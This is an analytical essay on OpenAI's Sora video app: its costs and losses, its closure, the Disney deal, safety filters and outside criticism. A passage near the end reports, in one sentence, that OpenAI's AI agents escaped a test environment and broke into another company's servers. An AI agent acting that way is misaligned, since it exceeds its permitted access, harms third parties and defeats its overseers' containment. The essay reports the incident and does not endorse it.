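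The headline of Constantin's article adds that OpenAI "killed Sora for the same reason", but the article attributes the closure to compute. Altman did talk about incentives in an April 2026 interview with the journalist Laurie Segall. Before compute ran short, OpenAI had considered moving Sora into ChatGPT. He said the company realised this would have led to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make", according to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026). A separate Sora app would probably have faced similar incentives if it had grown large enough to compete with TikTok.

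## Whether the app paid for research, and why it was closed

Altman wrote at launch that OpenAI would "hopefully make some money" from products like Sora to help pay for compute. The app seems to have lost money instead. OpenAI did not publish separate accounts for it, so figures for the loss depend on analysts' estimates, app store data and one unnamed source.

### The cost of a clip

In November 2025, Forbes estimated that Sora could be costing OpenAI about $15 million a day, or more than $5 billion a year. Futurism's *Sora-ing Costs* reported that Deepak Mathivanan, an analyst at Cantor Fitzgerald, had told the magazine that a ten-second clip might cost about $1.30 to make. According to Windows Central, he based this on about 40 minutes of total chip time per clip, spread over several chips working at once, at a rental price of just under $2 an hour for each chip.

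Mathivanan's estimate of the cost per clip is fairly credible. OpenAI was charging outside developers $1 for a clip of the same length, so its own cost would be close to Mathivanan's figure if it made no profit. In a Forbes video on Dailymotion, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis called the figure reasonable, though it depended on how often people used the more complex version of the model.

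The $15 million daily total is much less certain, because Forbes had to guess how many clips people made. At $1.30 each, it would pay for about 11.5 million clips. Rohan Sahai of the Sora team put the number at almost seven million, which would cost about $9 million. OpenAI may also have paid less for its chips than the rental price.

At these costs, OpenAI lost money even on the clips it sold. Futurism reported that users could make 30 free videos a day and buy ten more for about $4, or about 40 cents each. Mathivanan's estimate of $1.30 per clip would have to be more than three times too high for the paid clips to break even. At that estimated cost, someone who used the full free allowance would have cost OpenAI $39 a day. According to TechFinitive's *So long, Sora*, the company later cut the allowance to six, and Bill Peebles explained, "Our GPUs are melting" (GPUs are the chips that run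 AI models).

Futurism also cited an analyst who defended the losses as the usual way to build an internet business, in which a company attracts users first and works out how to charge them later. This suits social networks whose users film their own videos, but OpenAI had to pay to generate every Sora clip. The company could reasonably hope that clips would become cheaper to make, but the strategy still required users to stay until then.

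### The reported loss of $1 million a day

The figure people now repeat most often is a loss of $1 million a day. Jin and Toonkel (2026) reported it in *The Sudden Fall of OpenAI’s Most Hyped Product Since ChatGPT*, published in the *Wall Street Journal* on 29 March, five days after OpenAI announced the closure. They attributed it to one unnamed "person familiar with the matter", who said that Sora "was losing roughly a million dollars a day". They did not specify which months or costs the figure covered.

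Other outlets soon reported the loss as a cost. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI cuts Sora with $1M-a-day costs to free up resources* (2026), for example, reported that operating costs had reached about $1 million a day. Because a loss is costs minus revenue, the costs must have been somewhat higher than the loss, but Sora's revenue was so small that the difference hardly matters.

The Journal's figure is a fifteenth of Forbes's, but both could be roughly right if they describe different periods. Forbes made its estimate near the height of the app's popularity. The Journal gave its figure just after reporting that the number of users worldwide had peaked at about a million and then fallen below 500,000, according to the analytics firm Similarweb. At $1.30 a clip, $1 million a day pays for about 770,000 clips, or one and a half for each of 500,000 users, which is believable for an app that allowed six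 free clips a day.

### Revenue and falling use

PetaPixel's *The Sora Embarrassment is a Reflection of OpenAI's Juvenile Culture* (2026), an opinion piece, put the app's total revenue at $1.4 million, enough to cover the reported loss for less than a day and a half. The figure may leave out payments from developers, or from people who subscribed to ChatGPT partly for Sora, but even ten times that amount would have covered only two weeks.

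Revenue was also shrinking. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) cited Appfigures data showing new installs and user spending falling month after month. Downloads dropped 32% in December, normally a good month for apps, and Axios reported a further 45% drop in January. By then Sora had fallen out of the App Store's top 100, according to Sacra's *Why Sora failed*.

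Fast Company Middle East cited an outside estimate that Sora had just over a million weekly users in early 2026, compared with about 900 million for ChatGPT. This makes Olivia Moore's figure of three million daily users in March look even less likely.

The decline made Sora cheaper to run, because fewer people were making clips. But it weakened the best version of the funding argument, that Sora was a bet on a very large future business. OpenAI could justify losing money on each user while the audience was growing quickly, but by February the app was attracting about a third as many new users a month as in November.

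### A rough total

The app was open for 208 days, from 30 September 2025 to 26 April 2026. At a constant loss of $1 million a day, it lost about $208 million. The loss was probably not constant, so the table also shows the total under two other assumptions. The second applies the $9 million a day implied by Sahai's count to the first two months, when the app was most popular.

| Assumed daily loss | Total over 208 days |
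|---|---|
| $1 million throughout | $208 million |
| $9 million for 61 days, then $1 million | $696 million |
| $15 million throughout | $3.1 billion |

The last total is almost certainly too high, because Sora lost so many of its users. The first is probably too low, because the early months, when Sora had more users, would have cost more. All three leave out the cost of training Sora 2 and whatever OpenAI could have earned by using the chips for something else. They also leave out the value of anything the company learned from the app.

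Sora did not help pay for OpenAI's research, but its losses were far too small to bankrupt that research. Even several hundred million dollars is not a large sum for the company. Futurism reported that OpenAI had lost about $12 billion in one quarter of 2025. At $1 million a day, Sora would have lost about $92 million in a quarter, less than 1% of that.

Sora might still have helped OpenAI raise capital. Disney agreed to invest $1 billion, nearly five times the lowest estimate of the app's losses, which could have made Altman's argument look much better. But Disney would have received shares in return, and OpenAI could have sold those shares to someone else. It was already raising money without Disney, which did not take part in its most recent funding round, according to Hughes Hubbard's *Michael Traube Discusses Industry Implications After OpenAI’s Sora Shutdown*. Disney's investment would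 also have been less than 0.1% of the roughly $1.4 trillion that OpenAI had committed to data centres.

### The announcement of 24 March 2026

To outsiders, OpenAI seemed committed to Sora until the day before it announced the closure. In *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, Heath (2026) recalled that Fidji Simo, the head of applications, had said seven weeks earlier that the app was "really nailing creation" and had hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT. OpenAI released new editing tools for the app the week before the announcement and published an update to its content policies the day before.

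On 24 March, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI planned to shut Sora down. The company soon confirmed this in a four-sentence post that gave few details (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also said it would not add video generation to ChatGPT.

Executives began to look at Sora more critically after its growth stalled at the end of 2025. Jin and Toonkel reported that the Sora team was about to start training a new model to generate video inside ChatGPT, but OpenAI cancelled the project after working out the cost. The company then considered selling its existing video features through ChatGPT, but decided to drop them.

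The week before the announcement, Simo had told employees that OpenAI was "orienting aggressively" towards productivity and pausing all "side quests" to focus on coding and business users. Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* cited CNBC for the remarks. On the day it announced Sora's closure, OpenAI also scaled back another consumer project, its plans to handle purchases in ChatGPT. TechFinitive cited reports that the company had paused its plan for an erotic version of the chatbot as well.

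### The competition for chips

The only reason OpenAI gave for the closure in its statement to Engadget was the phrase "as we focus and compute demand grows".

Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI was weeks away from finishing a new AI model, code-named Spud, and needed chips for the coding and business products that would run on it. Its rival Anthropic was winning over programmers with its tool Claude Code, and OpenAI was trying to catch up with its own tool, Codex. According to Heath, every chip making Sora clips was one OpenAI could not use for Codex and its business products.

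OpenAI was also preparing to go public, and investors would look closely at products that lost money. Axios pointed out that closing Sora removed a category of copyright and safety risks before the listing. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets that year as Anthropic gained customers in coding and business.

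Altman tied the closure more closely to research in his April interview with Laurie Segall. In *Sam Altman Opens Up About Telling CEO of Disney*, Landymore quotes him as saying that OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on the next generation of "automated researchers and companies". He also said that he loved Sora and that good projects sometimes lose out because "they're not the most important thing".

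Greg Brockman added a technical reason in his interview with Big Technology. He called Sora "a different branch of the tech tree" from the GPT models behind ChatGPT, meaning that it was built very differently and OpenAI would have had to keep improving two kinds of model at once. ChatGPT could keep its popular image generator because that runs on the GPT architecture. Brockman's two priorities were a personal assistant and an AI that can solve hard problems, and he said OpenAI lacked enough compute even for those. On this account, cheaper clips would not have been enough to save Sora, because OpenAI would still have needed chips to train its successors.

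None of these explanations was about users' wellbeing. Çelebi (2026) nevertheless reported in *Altman reveals why Sora is coming to an end* that Altman had closed the app to avoid building the addictive features it needed to make money. This goes further than what Altman is quoted as saying in iHeartMedia's press release. There, his explanation begins "It's all about compute", and he worries about incentives only in the version inside ChatGPT. That worry may have made it easier to give up on Sora in ChatGPT, but there is no good evidence that it led OpenAI to close the app.

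### The end of the Disney deal

Fortune described the Disney agreement as a three-year deal that gave OpenAI exclusive rights to use the characters in its AI product. Disney also agreed to become a major OpenAI customer and planned to show Sora clips on its streaming service, Disney+.

Many Disney executives learned less than an hour before the public that Sora was closing, according to Jin and Toonkel. Disney's investment had not gone through, and a source told Axios that no money had changed hands. Heath called it a "handshake" deal. Michael Traube, a lawyer at Hughes Hubbard, suggested that OpenAI might have delayed the investment paperwork on purpose once the closure seemed likely. Altman told Segall that Josh D'Amaro, Disney's new chief executive, had responded to the news with "I get it".

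OpenAI also gave up a version of Sora that might have made more money than the app. Jin and Toonkel reported that OpenAI had begun testing a tool for companies, which Disney hoped to use from the spring for work such as marketing campaigns and special effects. A studio may spend a great deal on a few seconds of film, so it would find a clip that costs $1.30 to make cheap, but people making jokes for their friends are much less willing to pay. The app's losses are therefore poor evidence about whether a professional video tool could have helped fund research.

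### Whether the closure vindicates the critics

The closure supports the complaint that Sora used compute that OpenAI needed for more important work. OpenAI has an internal dashboard that shows how many chips each group receives, and Jin and Toonkel reported that some researchers had been surprised, before the closure, by how many went to the Sora team, since video tools earned little and did not improve the language models. Altman had said that Sora would not get a large share of OpenAI's compute. That may have been true, because even a small share can be surprising for a product that earns so little.

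OpenAI may have given the team its generous share partly to keep Peebles by supporting work he cared about, a motive that has little to do with either side's argument. In the spring of 2025, Meta tried to hire dozens of OpenAI's top researchers, including Peebles. OpenAI persuaded him to stay by giving him a raise, and soon afterwards his responsibilities grew to include the new video model and the app. Jin and Toonkel do not report that he stayed in exchange for those projects.

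OpenAI's new use for the chips gives the critics less support. They had contrasted Sora with curing cancer, but OpenAI wanted the chips largely for coding tools and business software. A spokeswoman told Jin and Toonkel that OpenAI was prioritizing whatever produced the most "long-term economic value". A video app with enough paying customers might have met that standard, whether or not it served the mission.

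Still, the new priorities were not purely commercial, because coding agents can speed up AI research as well as earn money. By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting that its own researchers relied heavily on them. A chip could therefore contribute more to both revenue and AGI by running Codex than by generating videos.

Closing Sora fits Altman's general argument that OpenAI needs to sell products to pay for research, because the company dropped a product that cost far more than it earned and concentrated on others that businesses were willing to pay for. The argument was a poor defence of Sora itself, because the app did not provide money for research.

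### Trying a product and stopping it

Altman defended the closure as a normal decision for a research company. TelecomLive's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman breaks silence on shutting down Sora* quotes him telling Segall that OpenAI had realised a few times that something was working so well "that we have to stop a bunch of other projects". He said this had happened with GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020.

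This is a reasonable defence of stopping. A company that never abandons a project either tries very little or wastes money on its failures, and OpenAI gave up on Sora faster than many large companies would have. Its leaders also could not have known before the launch that most people would try the app and then lose interest. Altman said that three or six months earlier he had not expected the next generation of models to be so close to something "very big and important". If so, the chips had become more valuable since the launch, and a decision that made sense in September could have stopped making sense by March.

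The decision to launch the app is harder to defend. OpenAI knew compute was scarce at the time, since Altman had published an essay about the shortage a week earlier. It also knew, or could easily have worked out, that offering free video would be expensive. A small trial of the cameo feature, without a public social network, could have tested much of the same demand for less money.

The experiment also left others worse off. Disney lost a partner, and users lost an app that some had spent hours making things in. In an extract from The Verge published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a critic named Gregory argued that in six months Sora had made it normal for people to be unsure whether the videos they see are real. "The consequences will reverberate even if the app is gone," he said. Other companies were making similar tools, so it is hard to know how much of this uncertainty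 Sora caused.

### Robotics and the plan to revive Sora

After the closure, the Sora team was supposed to focus on world simulation. Altman told staff that the team would work on longer-term projects such as robotics, and Brockman said that robotics would clearly be transformative but was "still a little bit in the research phase". But Peebles, who led the team, left in April.

In September 2026, The Information's *Jeffrey Katzenberg Teams Up with Former OpenAI Sora Head* reported that Peebles was returning to video and starting a company with Katzenberg, a veteran Hollywood executive. They planned to train their own video models and win over filmmakers, and were talking to potential investors.

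In October, The Information reported that OpenAI planned to revive Sora through this startup. According to a summary in 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), the two companies were discussing a deal that would give OpenAI shares in the startup and let the startup adapt Sora and sell software or other services that used it. They had not settled whether OpenAI would hand over the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, which AI developers usually guard closely. Neither company had commented publicly by 13 October.

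The deal would bring back the Sora model as a tool for professionals, but there was no report of a plan to bring back the social app. If the startup succeeded, OpenAI could eventually make money from Sora, possibly without supplying the chips.

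## What the launch shows about safety and commerce inside OpenAI

Hank Green judged OpenAI's leaders by the Sora app, and Public Citizen saw the app's launch as part of a pattern of reckless releases. Judging a company by one product is risky because companies launch products for many reasons.

The launch alone proves little about OpenAI's priorities, because a company that put safety first might release a video app if it thought the risks were small, and still be very strict about a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. Small decisions can reveal habits, but what OpenAI did about the risks it could foresee, many of which it had written down, is more useful evidence.

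### Tests before release

In the Sora 2 system card, published on launch day, OpenAI named misleading videos and the use of people's likenesses without consent as risks of the model. It had already listed both in its card for the first Sora in December 2024. The company also planned for violence, self-harm, terrorist material, sexual content and dangers to children.

OpenAI's software first checked the user's prompt and blocked the request if the video seemed likely to break the rules. After the model made a clip, other software checked the clip's frames and a transcript of its audio, and could block it before the user saw it.

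To test the filters, OpenAI collected thousands of prompts designed to produce forbidden content. It ran them through a version of Sora 2 that would not refuse them, then measured how many of the harmful clips the filters caught and how many harmless ones they let through. The error rates below are calculated from the results in the card.

| Content | Harmful clips missed | Harmless clips blocked |
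|---|---|---|
| Sexual content without a real person's likeness | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| Sexual content with a real person's likeness | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Self-harm | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| Violence and gore | 4.9% | 3.0% |
| Political persuasion | 4.5% | 1.3% |
| Extremism and hate | 3.2% | 0.9% |

These are decent results on prompts meant to cause trouble, but a small error rate matters in a large app. If one in a thousand of the seven million clips users made each day contained forbidden violence, a filter that missed 4.9% of those 7,000 clips would let through about 340 a day. OpenAI said it combined automated checks with human review and let users report clips, but it did not say how many reviewers it had.

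OpenAI relied on consent to protect people's likenesses. Users could not generate public figures from a text prompt, or any other real person who had not made a cameo. They could not upload videos, and OpenAI restricted uploads of realistic photos of people. Downloaded clips carried a moving watermark, and every file contained C2PA metadata, a standard record of its origin. OpenAI also tried to keep the public feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age.

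This was substantial work, and it is hard to argue that OpenAI ignored safety. But the published tests covered only whether individual clips broke the rules. Testers also tried to misuse likenesses, but OpenAI did not report how often they managed to impersonate someone without consent. It reported no test of whether the feed was bad for viewers, and the card does not mention copyright.

### What OpenAI changed after complaints

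OpenAI announced several changes in the six weeks after the launch. *OpenAI accused of ‘consistent and dangerous pattern’ rushing product to market* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2025) gives the dates of the agreements with King's family and with Cranston.

- **3 October 2025:** Altman promised owners of copyrighted characters more control over their use.
- **16 October:** OpenAI agreed with Martin Luther King Jr.'s family to prevent "disrespectful depictions" of him while it worked on better safeguards.
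- **20 October:** It announced an agreement with the actor Bryan Cranston, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and talent agencies.
- **Early November:** Answering a Japanese trade association that represents Studio Ghibli and large video game makers, OpenAI said it had set up safeguards against generating well-known characters without their owners' consent.

The problems reflect worse on OpenAI if it could have known about them earlier. Its rules already barred videos of living people who had not consented, but the safeguards failed in Cranston's case. Careful testing can still miss some failures of this kind.

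Copyright was different, because OpenAI had decided before the launch to let users generate characters unless the owners objected, and the owners were complaining about that decision rather than an unexpected fault. Axios suggested that releasing the app first let the owners see the potential market before choosing their approach. That may have been clever business, but OpenAI was experimenting with other people's property. The King clips were also fairly easy to foresee. OpenAI's card has a rule for "public figures" but does not mention the dead, and OpenAI could have guessed without a public trial that a family might object to a murdered relative being used in jokes.

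On 14 October, two weeks after the feed opened, OpenAI also announced a council of outside experts to advise it on wellbeing in ChatGPT and Sora. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) says the company had been consulting many of the members informally since earlier in the year, which makes the timing look less bad.

The former employee who told NPR that protections might weaken over time was right about one of the original safeguards, which OpenAI later relaxed. A cameo required people to record their own face and voice, but by March 2026 OpenAI was also letting users make videos from photos of family and friends if they attested that the people shown had consented. This rule relied on the uploader to tell the truth, though OpenAI applied stricter filters to these videos than to cameos and always added a watermark. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness,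 audio, and harmful content* dates the policy note to 23 March, the day before OpenAI announced the app's closure.

### Public Citizen's letter

Public Citizen asked OpenAI to withdraw Sora 2 from the public entirely, including the app, the website and developers' access. J.B. Branch, who works on technology policy there, made the request in *Urgent Demand for the Immediate Withdrawal of Sora 2 Video Generation Model* (2025), a letter dated 10 November. He accused OpenAI of "reckless disregard" for product safety, democracy and people's rights to their own likeness, and alleged a "consistent and dangerous pattern" of rushed releases.

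Branch's evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others:

- **Failed safeguards.** Branch cited reports that researchers had got past the protections against impersonation within a day of the launch and that people could easily remove the watermarks. OpenAI's agreement with Cranston is further evidence that the protections sometimes failed. But Branch went too far in calling the safeguards "non-existent in practice". He also cited a test by NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, in which Sora produced videos supporting 16 of 20 false claims. That is a poor result, but it means that four attempts failed.
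- **Harassment.** He described users making sexualised clips of women who had shared their cameos. His evidence about Sora came from a single *Business Insider* article, which can show that this happened but not how often. Ortutay and O'Brien mention a separate report by 404 Media of many Sora clips showing violence against women, so the problem probably went beyond a few users.
- **Addiction.** Branch called the feed "addictive" without citing a source. Later figures showed that most people who tried the app soon stopped using it.
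- **A pattern of rushed releases.** Three of the five sources he cited for criticism of OpenAI's habits appeared before Sora 2 came out. They show that people had criticised OpenAI before, but they cannot show that it rushed this launch.

Other evidence also suggests the launch was hurried. OpenAI gave the app to all its staff only about a week before the public got it, which left little time to act on what they found. Branch told Ortutay and O'Brien that many of the problems came from "design choices that they can make before releasing", which fairly describes the copyright policy. But the company's history is mixed, since it waited about ten months after showing the first Sora model before it opened the video tool to the public.

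Branch saw a parallel with ChatGPT. In the week before his letter, lawyers filed seven lawsuits accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, too early and despite internal warnings that it was manipulative. Public Citizen was not involved in the suits. Four of the people the suits concern died by suicide, so the accusations, if true, are much better evidence of a dangerous pattern than anything in the letter about Sora.

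The letter also demanded a process that "provides guarantees" against serious social risks before any release. Few new communication technologies could meet that standard, and the first version of Photoshop could not have. Branch would have had a stronger case if he had asked OpenAI to settle the copyright and likeness rules first and to keep the app small until the company had tested those rules on strangers.

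### Learning by releasing

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Ortutay and O'Brien's request for comment on the letter. It usually answers such criticism by saying that some problems appear only when people use a product. In the system card, it promised to keep learning from how people used Sora 2, and it said much the same about the Japanese complaint.

OpenAI had explained its policy of iterative deployment more than six months before the launch, in a statement quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, so it withheld its early language model GPT-2 over fears of malicious use. It now expects to build a series of steadily more useful systems and to be able to learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

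Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, criticised the same document, saying it subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). A company that followed this rule would almost always release a video feed, because any damage a feed does to its users is gradual and hard to prove.

Learning from use also works best when the early stages are small. OpenAI required invitations, but the app still spread quickly, and the company suspended the requirement in four countries about ten days after the agreement with Cranston. OpenAI could probably have learned within weeks from a few thousand invited strangers that people would make insulting clips of King, and far fewer people would have seen the clips.

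### What the attorneys general required

California and Delaware had influence over OpenAI because it wanted their attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025), dated 27 October, includes several conditions that could apply to a product like Sora:

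- On safety and security issues, directors of the new for-profit corporation must consider only the mission. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or AI system, or halt its release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair cannot be a director of the for-profit corporation but can attend its board meetings.
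- OpenAI must keep taking measures to reduce risks to "teens and others".
- The corporation must report publicly at least once a year on its progress towards the mission.

Delaware announced similar conditions the next day. The conditions came four weeks after the Sora launch, too late to govern it, but the safety committee was already in place. When OpenAI made the committee an oversight body, The Decoder reported that it had the power, along with the full board, to delay a release over safety concerns. The committee could therefore have delayed Sora 2, but it is not publicly known whether it ever discussed doing so. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to say in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025) whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes.

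The duty to put the mission first on safety issues would probably cover deepfakes and risks to teenagers. Kolter told O'Brien that his committee was "not just talking about existential concerns" and that its work included the effects of AI on people's mental health. The duty less clearly covers an endless feed, because OpenAI could argue that the committee oversees models and that a feed is product design. But the software that ranks a feed is also an AI system, and the committee can halt the release of AI systems.

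Before OpenAI's restructuring, the mission had priority over profit in all of the company's decisions. According to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), it now has priority only in decisions on safety and security. This narrower duty almost certainly does not cover the complaint about wasted compute, because whether to spend chips on memes is not a safety question. OpenAI launched Sora in September 2025, when the broader duty still applied, so critics who called the app a betrayal of the mission had a better legal argument then than they would have now.

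Even on safety, the rule does not exclude Altman's argument about funding. A director cannot approve a risky product to enrich shareholders, but one who believes OpenAI needs revenue to build AGI for everyone's benefit could say that the revenue serves the mission. The agreement does not specify how to treat that reasoning.

Much also depends on the directors. When the restructuring took effect, all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the for-profit board, so most of the people who are supposed to restrain the business also help run it. KPBS (2025) reported that OpenAI did not respond to a request for details about how it would protect the nonprofit's independence. Nathan Calvin of the policy group Encode, who co-signed the Not For Private Gain statement, told O'Brien that some of the commitments could be very important if board members took them seriously, or could prove to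 be only "words on paper".

### Safety staff who left in 2026

The people involved in the best-known disputes over OpenAI's safety culture in 2026 had worked on safety there. Those disputes are therefore relevant to the claim that the company puts products ahead of safety, although they did not concern Sora.

David Robinson, who had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models, announced his resignation in October 2026 in an essay in *The Atlantic* titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He wrote that "the time for trial and error is over" and that advanced AI needs safeguards more like those in nuclear power and aviation, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). He equated trial and error with iterative deployment and argued that it "guarantees periodic failures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's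 *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

Robinson criticised the trial-and-error method that OpenAI used to release Sora, but the standard he proposed would be excessive for a video app. Engineers design nuclear plants so carefully because one accident can be catastrophic and irreversible. OpenAI could remove a bad clip and change a rule the next day, although this did little to help people whose faces had already spread across the internet. Robinson's essay is therefore a stronger objection to releasing powerful AI agents this way than to releasing Sora.

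The same month, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that they had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. On 9 October, OpenAI said publicly that an investigation had found they broke clear policies on sensitive information. It called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

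The researchers gave a different account in a letter and in posts on X, ABC News reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said OpenAI told him the problem was how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. OpenAI had brought in METR to investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

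The researchers could have broken a rule while trying to make AI safer, so both accounts could be partly true. Outsiders would need to know what the researchers shared to judge whether dismissing them was reasonable. The dispute is about how far OpenAI should open itself to outside inspectors, which has little to do with whether it should run a video feed.

An older remark by Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling AI smarter than humans, is closer to the critics' complaint. When he left in May 2024, he said that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as quoted in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The Sora app came out sixteen months later, but it was the kind of product he might have meant. Gizmodo later listed a series of safety leaders who had left since him. People leave for many reasons, but so many safety departures make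 it harder to dismiss Leike's complaint as one person's grievance.

### Rival explanations for the launch

Either a weak concern for safety or pressure from investors could explain the launch. Investor pressure would account for the parts of the app that are hardest to justify as research. Free clips and an endless feed attract users quickly, and fast growth impresses investors even before there is any revenue. Former employees told NPR that the company was under this kind of pressure. But investors might equally have objected to an app that lost money on every clip, so their influence could explain a decision either to launch Sora or to cancel it.

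Competition with Meta could explain when OpenAI launched Sora, though probably not why it built the app. OpenAI's staff were already using Sora at about the time Meta released Vibes, so OpenAI must have built it earlier. At most, Vibes may have made the company less willing to delay, and there is no good public evidence that it changed the launch date. OpenAI's wish to keep Bill Peebles from leaving for Meta may have mattered more.

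OpenAI may also have believed in releasing products early. Its leaders had defended that policy long before Sora, and the quick changes to the rules on likenesses and characters are what one would expect from a company that wanted to learn from its users. This belief is a good explanation for releasing the Sora 2 model but a weaker one for the feed, because OpenAI promised to poll users on their wellbeing and then published no results. A company that released a feed to learn how it affected people would have had good reason to share its findings.

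The remaining explanation is that OpenAI had become two organisations, with product teams making apps while researchers worked on AGI. If so, an app from Fidji Simo's applications business might reveal little about the researchers' priorities. The product side did not necessarily neglect safety, either. Paoli (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s Fidji Simo says Meta’s team didn’t anticipate risks of AI products* that Simo's first task under Altman was to address mental health concerns.

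But Sora does not fit this division well. Peebles was responsible for both the model and the app, and his team competed with the language researchers for chips. OpenAI's leaders had to choose between the two groups, and that choice is better evidence of their priorities than the existence of an app team.
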